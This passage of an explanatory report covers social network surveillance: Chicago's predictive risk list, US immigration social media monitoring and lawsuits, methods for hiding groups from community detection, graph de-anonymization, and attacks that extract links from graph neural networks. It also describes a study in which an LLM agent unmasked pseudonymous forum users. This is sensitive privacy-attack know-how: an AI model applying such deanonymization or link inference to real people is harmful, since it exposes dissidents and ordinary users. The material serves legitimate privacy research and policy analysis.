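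The researchers' third proposal is that companies keep detailed records of each incident, including any evidence of who was responsible. The Chinese version of anoni.net's article, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), explains that some cases of digital repression have turned into physical harm and led to lawsuits or criminal investigations. If one of the 39 account holders were attacked, such records might show who had asked for the list and when. What a company may or must keep depends on local law and is still in dispute. The records would also contain much of what the operators had collected, including the list, so the company would have to protect them from theft and from governments that demand them. By 8 November, anoni.net could find no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals.

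## Network ties in US policing and immigration enforcement

Little is known about what happened to the people in the Iranian and Chinese files. In Chicago, researchers could follow people for a year after the police put them on the Strategic Subject List because of whom they knew. The network behind the list came from arrest records, not social media, but the police used it in the same way, to judge people by their neighbours in a graph.

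### Co-arrests as edges

Criminologists had found that people whose associates are murdered run a higher risk of being murdered themselves. The Illinois Institute of Technology used this finding to build a model for the Chicago Police Department. The model's graph linked two people if the police had arrested them together. Suppose the police arrest Ana with Ben and, separately, Ben with Chloe, and somebody later kills Chloe. Ben then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and Ana has a second-degree link.

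The first version used only the numbers of these two kinds of link from the past five years, with more weight on recent ones. The developers fitted a curve on which risk rose faster and faster with the count. For some people with many links, the estimated risk was thousands of times the general public's. This was probably an artefact of the curve, so the developers capped the figure at "500+".

An edge in this graph reflects police decisions as well as relationships. Two strangers arrested at the same party are linked, but close friends have no edge if the police never stop them. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods can therefore have more links than people elsewhere with similar friendships.

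The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Officers at headquarters reviewed the names and changed some of them. The list included 426 people when the department issued it in March 2013.

### Likely victims become suspects

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The department refused to choose people at random, which would have allowed the cleanest test, but the district quotas and headquarters review had kept some people with high scores off the list. The researchers compared the listed people with 17,754 arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim, weighting the arrestees to match the listed group more closely in age, race, arrest history and other respects. The listed people still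 had somewhat higher scores and more second-degree links, so the analysis adjusted for those too.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people compared with similar people |
|---|---|
| Killed or shot | No detectable difference |
| Arrested for murder | No detectable difference |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times as likely (9 people against 5) |
| Arrested for anything | No detectable difference |
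| Any recorded interaction with the police | 39% more likely |

Homicides in the city as a whole fell after the list appeared, but the fall had begun months earlier.

The shooting arrests are the most troubling result, though it is based on 14 people. Extra contact with the police did not explain the arrests. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. If so, the list may have helped solve some shootings, which Saunders and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But the model had picked these people because they were likely to be killed, and its data included nothing about whether they were violent. The researchers also considered whether police attention had provoked shootings. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, because they had dates for only five of the nine cases.

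The lack of any effect on victims is less surprising, because hardly anyone tried to protect them. Headquarters let district commanders decide what to do, and most told their officers to contact listed people. The researchers watched 48 presentations by commanders about their districts, and in more than two thirds nobody mentioned the list. A serious offer of help might have worked better, but the study can't show whether it would have.

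The predictions were also weak in practice. Over the year, three of the 426 listed people (0.7 percent) died by homicide, while the city had 405 homicides. The listed people's rate of death by homicide was more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record. But as with the Reddit forecasts, when an event is rare, nearly every flag can be wrong even if the relative risk is high.

### Later versions without the network

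The police disputed RAND's conclusion, according to Upturn (2017), a research group that studied the list. By the time RAND published, the department was using version 5, which no longer counted co-arrests. That version relied on people's own records, such as their age at their latest arrest, how often they had been shot or assaulted, and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, as well as on gang affiliation. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

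The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department's only training material for commanders dated from version 3 of the risk model and still listed co-arrests among the inputs. Commanders who relied on it would have thought the scores measured a person's connections. One commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while the department's data identified 16.3 percent as gang members.

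The programme also grew to cover everyone arrested at least once in a four-year period, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Gunshot victims with no arrests had no score because the department had no identification number for them. Scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, regardless of what people did during that time.

Arrests raised a score even if a court had acquitted the person. Police and social workers could visit a person with a high score, and anyone they visited could face harsher charges if arrested again. The county sheriff had access to the scores and prosecutors sometimes received them, although police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency saw them. The scores also helped to pick targets for arrest, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

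The developers reported that predictions improved over time and that 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Involvement in gun violence is a much broader outcome than being killed, and neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant expired. It had never obtained the algorithm from the institute, so it could hardly have continued alone.

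### Vetting noncitizens and watching critics

US immigration authorities look at social media directly, partly to vet people who hold or want a visa or another immigration benefit. The State Department made this vetting mandatory for student and exchange visas in June 2025 and extended it that December to H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers. Under a separate initiative, "Catch and Revoke", the State Department uses AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for grounds to revoke their visas. Much of the public detail is in the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) filed by the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other unions, which are suing to stop the monitoring. The unions rely partly on government cables and partly on press reports.

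Some visa applicants must set their social media profiles to public, and some people applying for immigration benefits must list every account name they have used in the past five years, according to the government's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026).

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also watches what the public posts about it. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) draws on federal contract data and a December investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and the University of California, Berkeley. In May 2025 ICE asked for a contractor to watch nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Bluesky and Reddit. The contractor would report negative references to ICE every day, rate posts as positive, neutral or negative, and track users'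 emotions and topics over weeks or months. That September ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia company, on an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years.

The office in charge is the ICE office that investigates staff misconduct. Its contractors also write dossiers on people they flag, with details such as workplace, Social Security number and criminal history, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that YAC News summarises.

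The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, says it is investigating threats against officers and the publication of their personal details. It denies suppressing free speech or conducting mass surveillance. It also says death threats have risen by 8,000 percent since Donald Trump returned to office, but would not give the annual count. Such a rise could mean 81 threats instead of one, or 8,100 instead of 100, and the case for monitoring would be much stronger with the larger numbers.

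According to ICE's August 2025 privacy assessment, searches use keywords associated with threats. This is narrower than the daily logs of criticism ICE had requested in May, so the agency may have scaled back the task. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people under investigation, told the Journal that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and nothing close to a true threat.

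### Which tools map connections

The public record contains much more about reading posts than about mapping ties:

| Tool or contract | What the record shows | Evidence about ties |
|---|---|---|
| Amivero order, 2025 | ICE sought reports on sentiment, topics and posting frequency | None in the published description |
| ICE procurement document, reported in 2025 | ICE wanted a contractor to monitor threats and sentiment | Asks for a subject's possible relatives and associates |
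| Penlink | ICE explained in writing why it needed this vendor | Says the tools help to "link subjects" |
| Giant Oak search tool | DHS reviewed its privacy risks | Mentions information on targets' associates |
| Zignal Labs and Palantir | ICE bought monitoring software and an immigration platform | The purchases alone don't show any |

The Intercept published the request for information on relatives and associates. ICE's *Statement of Objectives* says such monitoring is meant to find threats to the agency's employees and facilities, as well as "disruptions" to its operations, a word that could cover a lawful protest. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) of the Giant Oak tool says that the targets are foreigners but that their associates may be citizens or permanent residents.

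In these documents, ICE has asked contractors to start from a named person and find people connected to that person, which is a search along a graph's edges. None of the passages describes community detection. The links in ICE's phrase "link subjects" could come from follows, phone locations or shared addresses.

The remaining claims are mostly inferences from what the products can do. The unions cite press reports about the tools to allege that the government's systems could process the online activity of all 55 million US visa holders. Schwenk (2025), in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, reports the Zignal purchase, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists a $30 million award to Palantir for a platform called ImmigrationOS. However, a customer may buy a product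 that offers network mapping and never use that feature.

The rules requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts would make network analysis easy. Cambridge Analytica had to match profiles to voter records by name and birthday, whereas visa officials get the account name from the applicant. On many platforms, a public profile also shows whom the applicant follows and who comments on their posts. Those people aren't applying for visas themselves and may be US citizens. Whether officials record these ties isn't documented.

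### The lawsuits

The three unions sued in October 2025. They argue that the government searches noncitizens' posts for opinions it dislikes, such as criticism of Israel or of the Trump administration, and threatens to punish them through the immigration system. They say this violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the law on how federal agencies make decisions. They quote officials at length. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on green cards, wrote that "EVERYONE should be on notice". The day after the unions sued, the State Department posted that Bluesky "is a great place to research visa revocations".

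Officials defend the policy on security grounds. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order under which foreigners in the country must not "bear hostile attitudes" towards its citizens, culture or government. The White House said visa decisions protect national security and foreign policy.

The government has so far argued mainly that the case doesn't belong in court. Congress requires people to challenge deportation through their own removal cases, and the U.S. Attorney's Office says the order the unions want would interfere with those cases. The unions reply that they are challenging surveillance and threats, which come before any removal case. The government also says the unions lack standing, meaning they haven't shown a concrete injury that a court can remedy. It relies on *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision that people can't sue merely because a surveillance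 programme exists and makes them afraid, but must show that it affects them specifically.

People suing over secret monitoring have difficulty showing that it affected them. According to YAC News, ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it captures. The government's rule keeps courts from ruling on programmes that may never affect the people suing, but if applied strictly, it would protect a covert programme better than an open one.

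Femia (2026) reports in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* that in October 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. Femia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions. The ruling doesn't decide whether the monitoring is unlawful or as extensive as the unions say.

Other challenges have had mixed results. Two documentary film organisations sued in 2019 over the rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts. An appeals court rejected the suit in June 2025 because the organisations hadn't shown that winning would remedy their injuries (Bloomberg Law, *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers*, 2025). In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a student newspaper and two foreign students are challenging the legal provisions for deportation and visa revocation. The court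 found early in the case that they had adequately alleged standing.

In July 2026 a judge in Washington paused a policy that let officials deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation research. The judge considered the policy unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination, according to Biz Legal Services' *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026). The policy could easily have covered a foreign researcher who studied toxic communities on Reddit or Bluesky.

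### What people stopped posting and joining

The unions say that members have deleted accounts, made accounts private and erased old posts. Some have given up leadership roles, and some prospective members decided not to join. Citizens have also kept quiet to protect foreign relatives and colleagues. These last cases suggest that people already expect the government to judge them by their ties, whether or not any agency maps those ties.

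There is less evidence about individuals. One member of the Communications Workers of America, worried about a citizenship application, made one account private and deleted another. A retired member of the American Federation of Teachers changed their union activities and their behaviour away from social media. Another member of the teachers' union held back from applying for immigration benefits. The U.S. Attorney's Office doesn't deny that the first member made those changes, but says they don't amount to an injury under the disclosure rules, since the member did the opposite of making accounts public. The office also objects that the unions never said the third member had planned to apply.

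Lawyers selected these accounts for a lawsuit, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. They also deal more with posting and union membership than with whom people follow. The unions do report that members changed how they engage with the unions online, partly for fear of exposing their contacts. Some social media accounts that members had relied on for information also went quiet, though the government points out that nobody has said who ran them.

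Deleting messages or accounts may protect people less than they hope. Maxwell (2026) reports in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* that profiles compiled for ICE can include deleted messages. Applicants who must list the account names they have used in the past five years must include accounts they have since deleted.

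## Hiding a group from community detection

People who fear that officials will judge them by their connections can change those connections instead of deleting their accounts. If members of a group remove some of their links to each other and add links to people outside the group, a community detection program may no longer find the group. Researchers call this community hiding or community deception.

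### How much an observer has to see

The idea goes back to *The impact of unlinkability on adversarial community detection* (Nagaraja, 2010), which measured how much of a real social network an observer must collect to learn who belongs to which community. Observers who chose carefully whom to watch did better than those who watched people at random. Anonymous communication gave members only a little protection. According to *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (Manatova, Moriano and Camp, 2026), Nagaraja also found that a few extra ties to central people can make a group harder to detect.

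A group can't assume that an observer has too little data to detect it. *Eight Friends Are Enough* (Bonneau, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) studied Facebook when it showed search engines eight of each user's friends, and found that those eight were enough to detect community structure.

### Cut inside, connect outside

In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2018) proposed DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), a rule simple enough for people without technical training. A group that can make b changes ends d friendships among its members and uses the other b − d changes to befriend outsiders. Both kinds of change lower modularity, which measures how much denser a group's ties are than they would be by chance.

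To hide their group, members need to know only who belongs to it, not how the wider network is connected or which algorithm the observer uses. On Facebook, they would unfriend one another and send friend requests to classmates, neighbours or even strangers, some of whom would accept.

Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms, including Louvain, on the networks behind three terrorist attacks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and random graphs. Each test began with a group that the algorithm had already found. The program then made random changes to the group's ties in small rounds, until the number of changes roughly equalled the number of members. DICE hid the groups with varying success and was least effective against the Infomap algorithm. The balance between cutting and adding ties made little difference, so a group could mostly add ties if enough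 outsiders accepted them.

To measure success, Waniek and colleagues averaged two numbers, which later researchers call M1 and M2:

M1 = (communities containing members − 1) / [(all communities − 1) × most members in any one community]

M2 = outsiders who share a community with a member / all outsiders

Both are 0 if the program returns the group exactly. M1 rises as the members scatter, and M2 rises as outsiders surround them.

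### The choir tries to disappear

In the graph of six friends, suppose Ana drops Ben, a fellow choir member, and befriends Eva from the football team. The choir now has two internal edges, its members' edge counts add up to 6, and the team's add up to 8:

Q = [2/7 − (6/14)²] + [3/7 − (8/14)²] = 0.204

The swap has lowered the score from 0.357, but the division into the choir and the team still has the highest score of any division of the six people. The next-best division, which leaves Ana in a group of one, scores 0.143. A program that maximises modularity would still return the choir and the team, so the group is not hidden, and M1 and M2 are both 0.

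| Changes | Score of "choir and team" | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | Choir and team |
| Ana drops Ben and befriends Eva | 0.204 | Choir and team |
| Ana also drops Chloe, and Ben befriends Finn | 0.031 | Ana and Eva against the rest, or Ben and Chloe against the rest (0.122 each) |

The second swap does hide the choir. M1 is 0.5 and M2 is 1 whichever of the tied divisions the program returns. But Ana now has no friends in the choir, and only one of the choir's three friendships is left. Valeria Fionda and Giuseppe Pirrò addressed this problem in 2018 with a "Deception Score", which measures whether the members can still reach one another, how widely they are spread, and how well outsiders conceal them.

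The first swap also shows why a fall in modularity is a poor measure of hiding, although many researchers have used it. In *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that modularity can even rise when a community is split. They built a network of 200 nodes in five communities and divided the largest, which had 100 nodes, in half. This separated 2,500 pairs of nodes that had belonged together, yet modularity rose from 0.405 to 0.728. They recommend the adjusted Rand index instead, which measures how often two divisions of a network agree on whether a pair of nodes belongs together, corrected for chance.

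### Hiding one person

One member may want to leave the detected community while the rest stay. In *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei (2024) look for the smallest change to a person's ties that would make the algorithm place that person elsewhere. The result could be advice such as "if you unfollow X and Y, the program will no longer put you in community Z". A model learns by trial and error which ties to cut inside the community and which to add outside it, running the detection algorithm after each change.

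The largest of their five test networks has 6,386 Facebook users. They trained the model against one algorithm, Greedy, and also tested it against two others. Here are its success rates, with those of random changes in brackets:

| Changes allowed | Greedy | Louvain | Walktrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29% (20%) | 48% (42%) | 32% (20%) |
| 34 | 34% (24%) | 56% (49%) | 32% (27%) |
| 68 | 45% (36%) | 66% (64%) | 36% (34%) |

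Sixty-eight changes is a lot, since the average user in this network has about 68 friends. The definition of success is also lenient. A person counts as hidden if the old and new communities overlap by no more than half, so someone who moved from one community of 100 to another could still share a community with 50 of the same people. On a smaller network of words, lowering the overlap limit from 0.5 to 0.3 cut the success rate from 72 to 62 percent at the middle budget.

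The random method picks any user in the network, then removes the tie between that user and the person hiding if there is one, or adds one if there isn't. Hardly any of the 6,386 users are already friends with that person, so the method mostly adds strangers as friends. Against Louvain with 68 changes, it did about as well as the trained model, and it removes almost no friendships and doesn't require knowing who is connected to whom. This may be the study's most useful result for an ordinary user, provided that dozens of strangers accept the friend requests.

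An observer may also be looking for people in important positions, as the Iranian organisation that picked out 39 accounts may have been. Waniek and colleagues suggest that a person introduce their best-connected friend to several of their less connected friends, then drop the best-connected one. Doing this twice disguised ringleader Mohamed Atta's leading position in the network of the September 11 attackers. But looking less important doesn't hide which community a person belongs to. When Bernini and colleagues tried the same method for that purpose on the Facebook network, it worked against Greedy in at most 8 percent of cases.

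### Changes that don't stand out

An observer may notice that somebody has tampered with a graph if, for instance, a person suddenly has no ties. Fang and colleagues therefore change edges only in ways that keep each person's number of ties the same. In the original six-person graph, such a change could replace the friendships Ana–Ben and Eva–Finn with Ana–Eva and Ben–Finn. The score of "choir and team" then falls to 0.071, and the best divisions, which score 0.122, split up the choir. However, this change requires Eva and Finn to end their friendship, although they had nothing to hide.

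The program starts with random rewirings, combines and mutates them over 500 rounds, and keeps those that disrupt the detected communities most with the fewest changes. On three small networks, it matched or beat two earlier methods that don't preserve the number of ties. However, it is designed to disrupt the division of the whole network, so even a large disruption could leave a particular group intact.

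Keeping the number of ties constant doesn't help if the observer also uses what people write. A graph neural network uses people's attributes as well as their ties, so it can still detect a group whose members resemble one another after they have cut ties among themselves. Manatova and colleagues extend DICE to change attributes too. When a member gains an outside tie, their method picks the person in the outside community whose attributes are most similar to the member's, then replaces the member's attributes with that community's average.

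In artificial networks with sharply separated communities, this raised M2 to more than six times what DICE achieved, though DICE's score was very low. Where communities were already poorly separated, the improvement could be as small as 2 percent. How well DICE hid a group depended largely on how many of the group's ties led outside and how much its members' attributes resembled those of other communities. Close-knit groups whose members differ from the people around them are therefore the hardest to hide, and they are also the groups that most need hiding.

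Changing attributes is also hard in practice. In the data it means overwriting a list of numbers, but on a social network Ana would have to post like a footballer. The budget counts only changes to ties, so it leaves out this effort. The changes can also give the group away. When communities had very distinct attributes, altering 21 to 30 of 1,000 nodes was enough for a statistical test to detect the changes in about half the trials.

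### When the observer repairs the graph

All these tests assume an observer who accepts the altered graph as it is. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, let the observer respond. The observer doesn't know which edges are false, but tries to lower the quantity

R = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ²

The upper sum runs over all edges and the lower one over all nodes, and x describes a node's attributes. If x is 1 for choir members and −1 for footballers, R is 4/6, or 0.67, in the original graph, where only Chloe–Dan joins a choir member to a footballer. When Ana replaces her link to Ben with one to Eva, R rises to 1.33. Deleting Ana–Eva brings it back to 0.67, and restoring Ana–Ben leaves it unchanged. The observer can therefore undo the swap without having seen the original graph. The same procedure might also delete the real friendship between Chloe and Dan,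 but this matters little to an observer looking for groups.

Niu and colleagues then treat the contest as a game in which the hider moves first and anticipates the repair. These are their results for the Louvain algorithm on a network of 5,304 co-authors:

| Situation | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.040 | 0.375 |
| Hiding, with no response | 0.059 | 0.452 |
| Hiding, then repair | 0.039 | 0.367 |
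| Hiding that anticipates the repair | 0.048 | 0.423 |

The observer's repair wiped out the hider's entire gain. When the hider anticipated the repair, it kept 44 percent of the gain in M1 and 63 percent in M2. The most effective changes were the easiest to spot, so the hider did better with less effective changes between less similar people. In one example, deleting a single edge moved the target, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to another community until the observer restored the edge. The hider needed two less obvious changes to avoid this reversal.

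Even without repair, the targets were far from hidden. If ten targets fall into three of ten communities, with six targets in one community, M1 is 0.037. Spreading the other four targets across three communities instead of two raises M1 only to 0.056. This increase is roughly the size of the improvement in the table.

### Who could use these methods

| Method | Budget | Networks | Measure of success | What the hider must know |
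|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waniek and colleagues | About one change per member | Three terrorist networks, social network fragments of 61 to 786 people, random graphs | Average of M1 and M2 | Who belongs to the group |
| Bernini and colleagues | Half, one or two times the number of edges per node | Five networks of 34 to 6,386 nodes | Old and new community overlap by at most half | The whole graph, and how to run the observer's algorithm |
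| Fang and colleagues | Up to 20% of all edges | A karate club (34), dolphins (62), co-authors (379) | Adjusted Rand index for the whole network | The whole graph, and how to run the observer's algorithm |
| Manatova and colleagues | 1% to 100% of the group's internal edges | Artificial networks of 1,000 nodes; Wikipedia, Facebook and Bitcoin networks of 2,405 to 7,880 | M1 and M2 | All communities and everyone's attributes |
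| Niu and colleagues | One change per target | Six networks of 2,708 to 169,343 nodes | M1 and M2 | The graph and everyone's attributes, but not the observer's algorithm |

Only DICE suits people who can see little of the network beyond their own friends. Bernini and colleagues suggest that other users could scrape the part of the network around them and watch for signs of success, such as no longer getting advertisements aimed at the community. This takes a lot of work, and the signs are uncertain. Several people hiding at once may also undo one another's changes.

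A platform has the whole graph, so it could tell users which ties to change to avoid detection. This advice would be more useful against outsiders who copy the graph than against the platform's own analysis, since the platform could leave out anyone who asks, without users having to drop friends. To protect users from outsiders, the platform could also hide friend lists or add noise to the data it releases.

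### What hiding costs and what it leaves exposed

When a group hides by cutting ties between its members, it loses real connections, which a protest movement needs to pass on warnings and organise. This is harder on the group than adding ties to outsiders, but Manatova and colleagues found that it generally worked better against the graph neural network. Adding ties can also harm the outsiders. If a stranger accepts a dissident's friend request, an observer who judges people by their connections may start to suspect the stranger.

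Deleting a friendship doesn't necessarily hide it, because the platform can keep a record of it and anyone who copied the graph earlier can compare the two versions. On Bluesky, follows are public, so copying the graph takes no special access. The deletions could also draw attention to the group, since a dozen people who unfriend one another in the same week are easier to notice than a dozen friends. Hiding therefore works best before anyone is watching, but that is also when people have the least reason to give up friendships for it.

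Community hiding is a defence against an observer who doesn't yet know that the group exists, or who knows only some of its members. It doesn't help when the observer already has a membership list, as with the private Telegram group. Even if the graph reveals nothing, a system like the S2T platform can sort people by politics from the text of their posts alone.

Observers can also switch to Infomap or repair the graph. Waniek and colleagues advise security agencies to develop specialised tools that consider what the nodes and links represent. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Pinar, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security agency, also worked on the observer's side in *An Example of Counter-Adversarial Community Detection Analysis*, which the laboratory published in 2018.

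DICE may therefore well hide a group from an outsider who has one recent copy of the graph and standard software, but it probably won't hide the group from a platform, or from a state that can compel a platform to hand over its records.

### Journalists, criminals and fake accounts

Researchers disagree about who needs protecting from whom. Manatova and colleagues call the person hiding a group the "defender" and the observer the "adversary". Niu and colleagues call the person hiding the group the "attacker" and the detection system the "defender", and one of their examples is a money-laundering group. The person hiding the group could make the same edge changes in either case.

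Bernini and colleagues warn that criminals could use their method to evade the network analysis that police rely on for public safety. They also argue that it could protect journalists and opposition activists under authoritarian governments, and they want any platform to assess the effects thoroughly before offering such a tool. Waniek and colleagues hoped to help both activists who want to conceal themselves and agencies that want to understand how terrorists do so.

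The case for publishing these methods is fairly strong. Criminals hardly need research to know that they should avoid open contact with one another, and the more sophisticated methods require data that neither they nor activists usually have. Police can often get a warrant for phones or messages once they suspect someone, so hiding a group from community detection doesn't end an investigation. An activist whom the security services find may not get a second chance. The case is weaker for crimes such as money laundering, where police rely on network analysis to notice the crime in the first place.

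Influence operations may benefit more than either. An operator loses nothing by cutting all the friendships among its fake accounts and adding outside ties. It could also remove ties that might expose the operation, such as those between GoLaxy's engineers and two of its suspected fake accounts. The operator needs no member's consent for any of this, whereas a choir has to persuade Ana to end her friendships with Ben and Chloe.

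## What published graphs and trained models reveal, and what differential privacy costs

Rearranging their friendships does little to protect users when a company shares its whole graph. Companies have long given graphs to advertisers and researchers after replacing the names with numbers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, showed that this protection is weak. They ignored the names in a graph of who followed whom on Twitter, then recovered many of the names by comparing the graph with one of contacts on the photo-sharing site Flickr.

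### How a pattern of ties identifies a person

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten contacts from 1,000 people. People mostly befriend friends of friends, which makes some combinations much more likely than others. Even so, two users rarely have the same set of contacts. When people join a second site, they tend to reconnect with some of the same contacts.

Suppose a site publishes the graph of six friends with numbers instead of names, and an observer who knows the six has worked out that number 3 is Chloe. Of the three numbers connected to hers, two have two friends each and one has three, so the one with three must be Dan. The observer can't tell Ana from Ben, because each is friends only with the other and with Chloe. But if the file also gives everyone's religion, and Ana and Ben have the same one, the observer learns Ana's religion without knowing which number is hers.

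Narayanan and Shmatikov automated this reasoning. Their program starts with "seeds", pairs of accounts known to belong to the same person. For each unmatched Flickr account, it looks for the Twitter account that shares the most matched contacts, correcting for the advantage that popular accounts have. It accepts the best candidate only if that candidate scores clearly higher than the second-best and a search from Twitter back to Flickr gives the same pair. Each accepted pair then helps to match others. In trial runs with too few seeds, the program stalled after a few dozen correct matches, but above very roughly 15 to 45 seeds, the matches spread through much of the network.

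In the main experiment, the Twitter graph had 224,000 accounts, the Flickr graph had 3.3 million, and the program received 150 seeds. To check the results, the researchers used about 27,000 pairs of accounts with matching names or usernames. The program matched 30.8 percent of these correctly and 12.1 percent wrongly, and left 57 percent unmatched. (Well-connected accounts count for more in these figures.)

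The 12 percent error rate is a share of all known pairs. Of the matches the program made, 28 percent were wrong, which is too many for anyone to rely on a single match. However, 41 percent of the wrong matches were to a direct contact of the right person, so a human investigator could probably have corrected some of them.

The seeds came from the known pairs, and a real attacker would have to find them some other way. People who use the same name on two sites may also be easier to match than others. But the method should work better on networks that overlap more. Few people used both sites at the time, and those who did had less than 15 percent of their relationships in common across the two.

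### Posts and deleted edges

Language models can now identify people from what they write, without any graph. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew from linked LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and let the agent search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

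They also matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, using a method strict enough that 99 percent of its matches were correct. An older technique, which Narayanan and Shmatikov developed for anonymous film ratings, found 0.1 percent of the users, while language models found 45.1 percent. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the best candidates, since a similarity search without this step found only 4.4 percent. The result depends heavily on the material, and the models found only 2.8 percent when linking each person's accounts across Reddit's film forums.

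Lermen and colleagues point out that the Hacker News profiles in their study were easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, whose owners may take more care. But the agent apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing them. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but few people could have afforded to hire one for every account on a forum. Accounts identified from their posts could also serve as seeds for matching the rest of a graph.

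Some publishers delete sensitive edges before they release a graph. In *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such edges from what remained. Their program reached an AUC of 0.999 when it had all the information in the remaining structure, and it recovered up to 74 percent of the hidden edges in a more realistic setting. They tested it on a knowledge graph, which records facts about people and things, and friendships may be harder to predict than those facts. Still, if a user deletes a friendship to hide it, the remaining ties may reveal it.

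### What a trained model gives away

A company that keeps its graph private can still reveal parts of it through a model trained on that graph. For example, a social network might hire an outside firm to build a graph neural network that detects fake accounts, then send the firm some of the model's predictions so that the firm can correct errors. For each account, the firm sees only the probability of each label.

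He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, showed that such probabilities can reveal who is connected to whom. The model mixes each node's data with that of its neighbours, so connected nodes tend to get similar probabilities. The simplest attack just measures the similarity of two nodes' probabilities and guesses that the most similar pairs are connected. An observer who knows more can train a program to do this better. These are the AUCs for the most and least vulnerable of the eight datasets in the simplest attack:

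| What the observer has | Citations between papers (Citeseer) | Chemical data (ENZYMES) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's probabilities | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| Also a separate graph to practise on | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| Also part of the hidden graph | 0.973 | 0.882 |

All eight datasets were about citations or chemistry, so the attack could work better or worse on friendships. The tests also used equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, which hides how common connections are in the full network. On Citeseer, a version of the attack that makes yes-or-no guesses found 99 percent of the connected pairs, and 79 percent of its positive guesses were right.

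If the attack had the same error rates on a network of 1,000 people with 5,000 friendships, it would report nearly 137,000 friendships, of which fewer than 4 percent would be real. Most reports would be false because about 99 percent of the network's 499,500 pairs of people are not friends. The resulting copy of the graph would be very poor, but an observer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that two particular people were friends could raise that estimate to 79 percent if the attack reported a friendship between them.

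In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave the observer even less information, only a single embedding of a whole graph. The observer also has a subgraph and tries to tell whether the graph contains it. Their program, trained on similar graphs, reached an AUC of up to 0.98 on proteins, but as low as 0.64 on one set of molecules.

The graphs in these tests were small, averaging 16 to 284 nodes, and each subgraph contained 20 to 80 percent of its graph's nodes. The results therefore don't show that anyone could find a group of three people in the embedding of a national network. A more plausible risk is that someone who knows most of a forum's members and their ties could check whether a published embedding represents that forum. Zhang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the embedding made the attack much less successful, and that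 a moderate amount of noise only slightly reduced the embedding's usefulness for classifying graphs.

Developers can run attacks like these on their own models. *Convergent Privacy Framework for Multi-layer GNNs through Contractive Message Passing* (2025) proposes simulating an attacker before a model is deployed, to see whether the attacker can tell which nodes or edges were in the training data. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers six attacks on models that combine graphs with language models. One guesses a person's label by majority vote of the neighbours' labels. That attack relies on homophily, so a developer can't remove the risk just by fixing the model. An audit can also miss a better attack that nobody has invented yet.

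### Protecting one edge or one person

Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds whatever attack the observer uses. It applies to procedures that involve chance, such as publishing a count after adding random noise. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Private Algorithm for Community Detection*, use the standard definition for graphs. A procedure M is private if, for any two graphs G and G′ that differ by one edge, and any set of outputs X,

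P[M(G) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[M(G′) ∈ X] + δ
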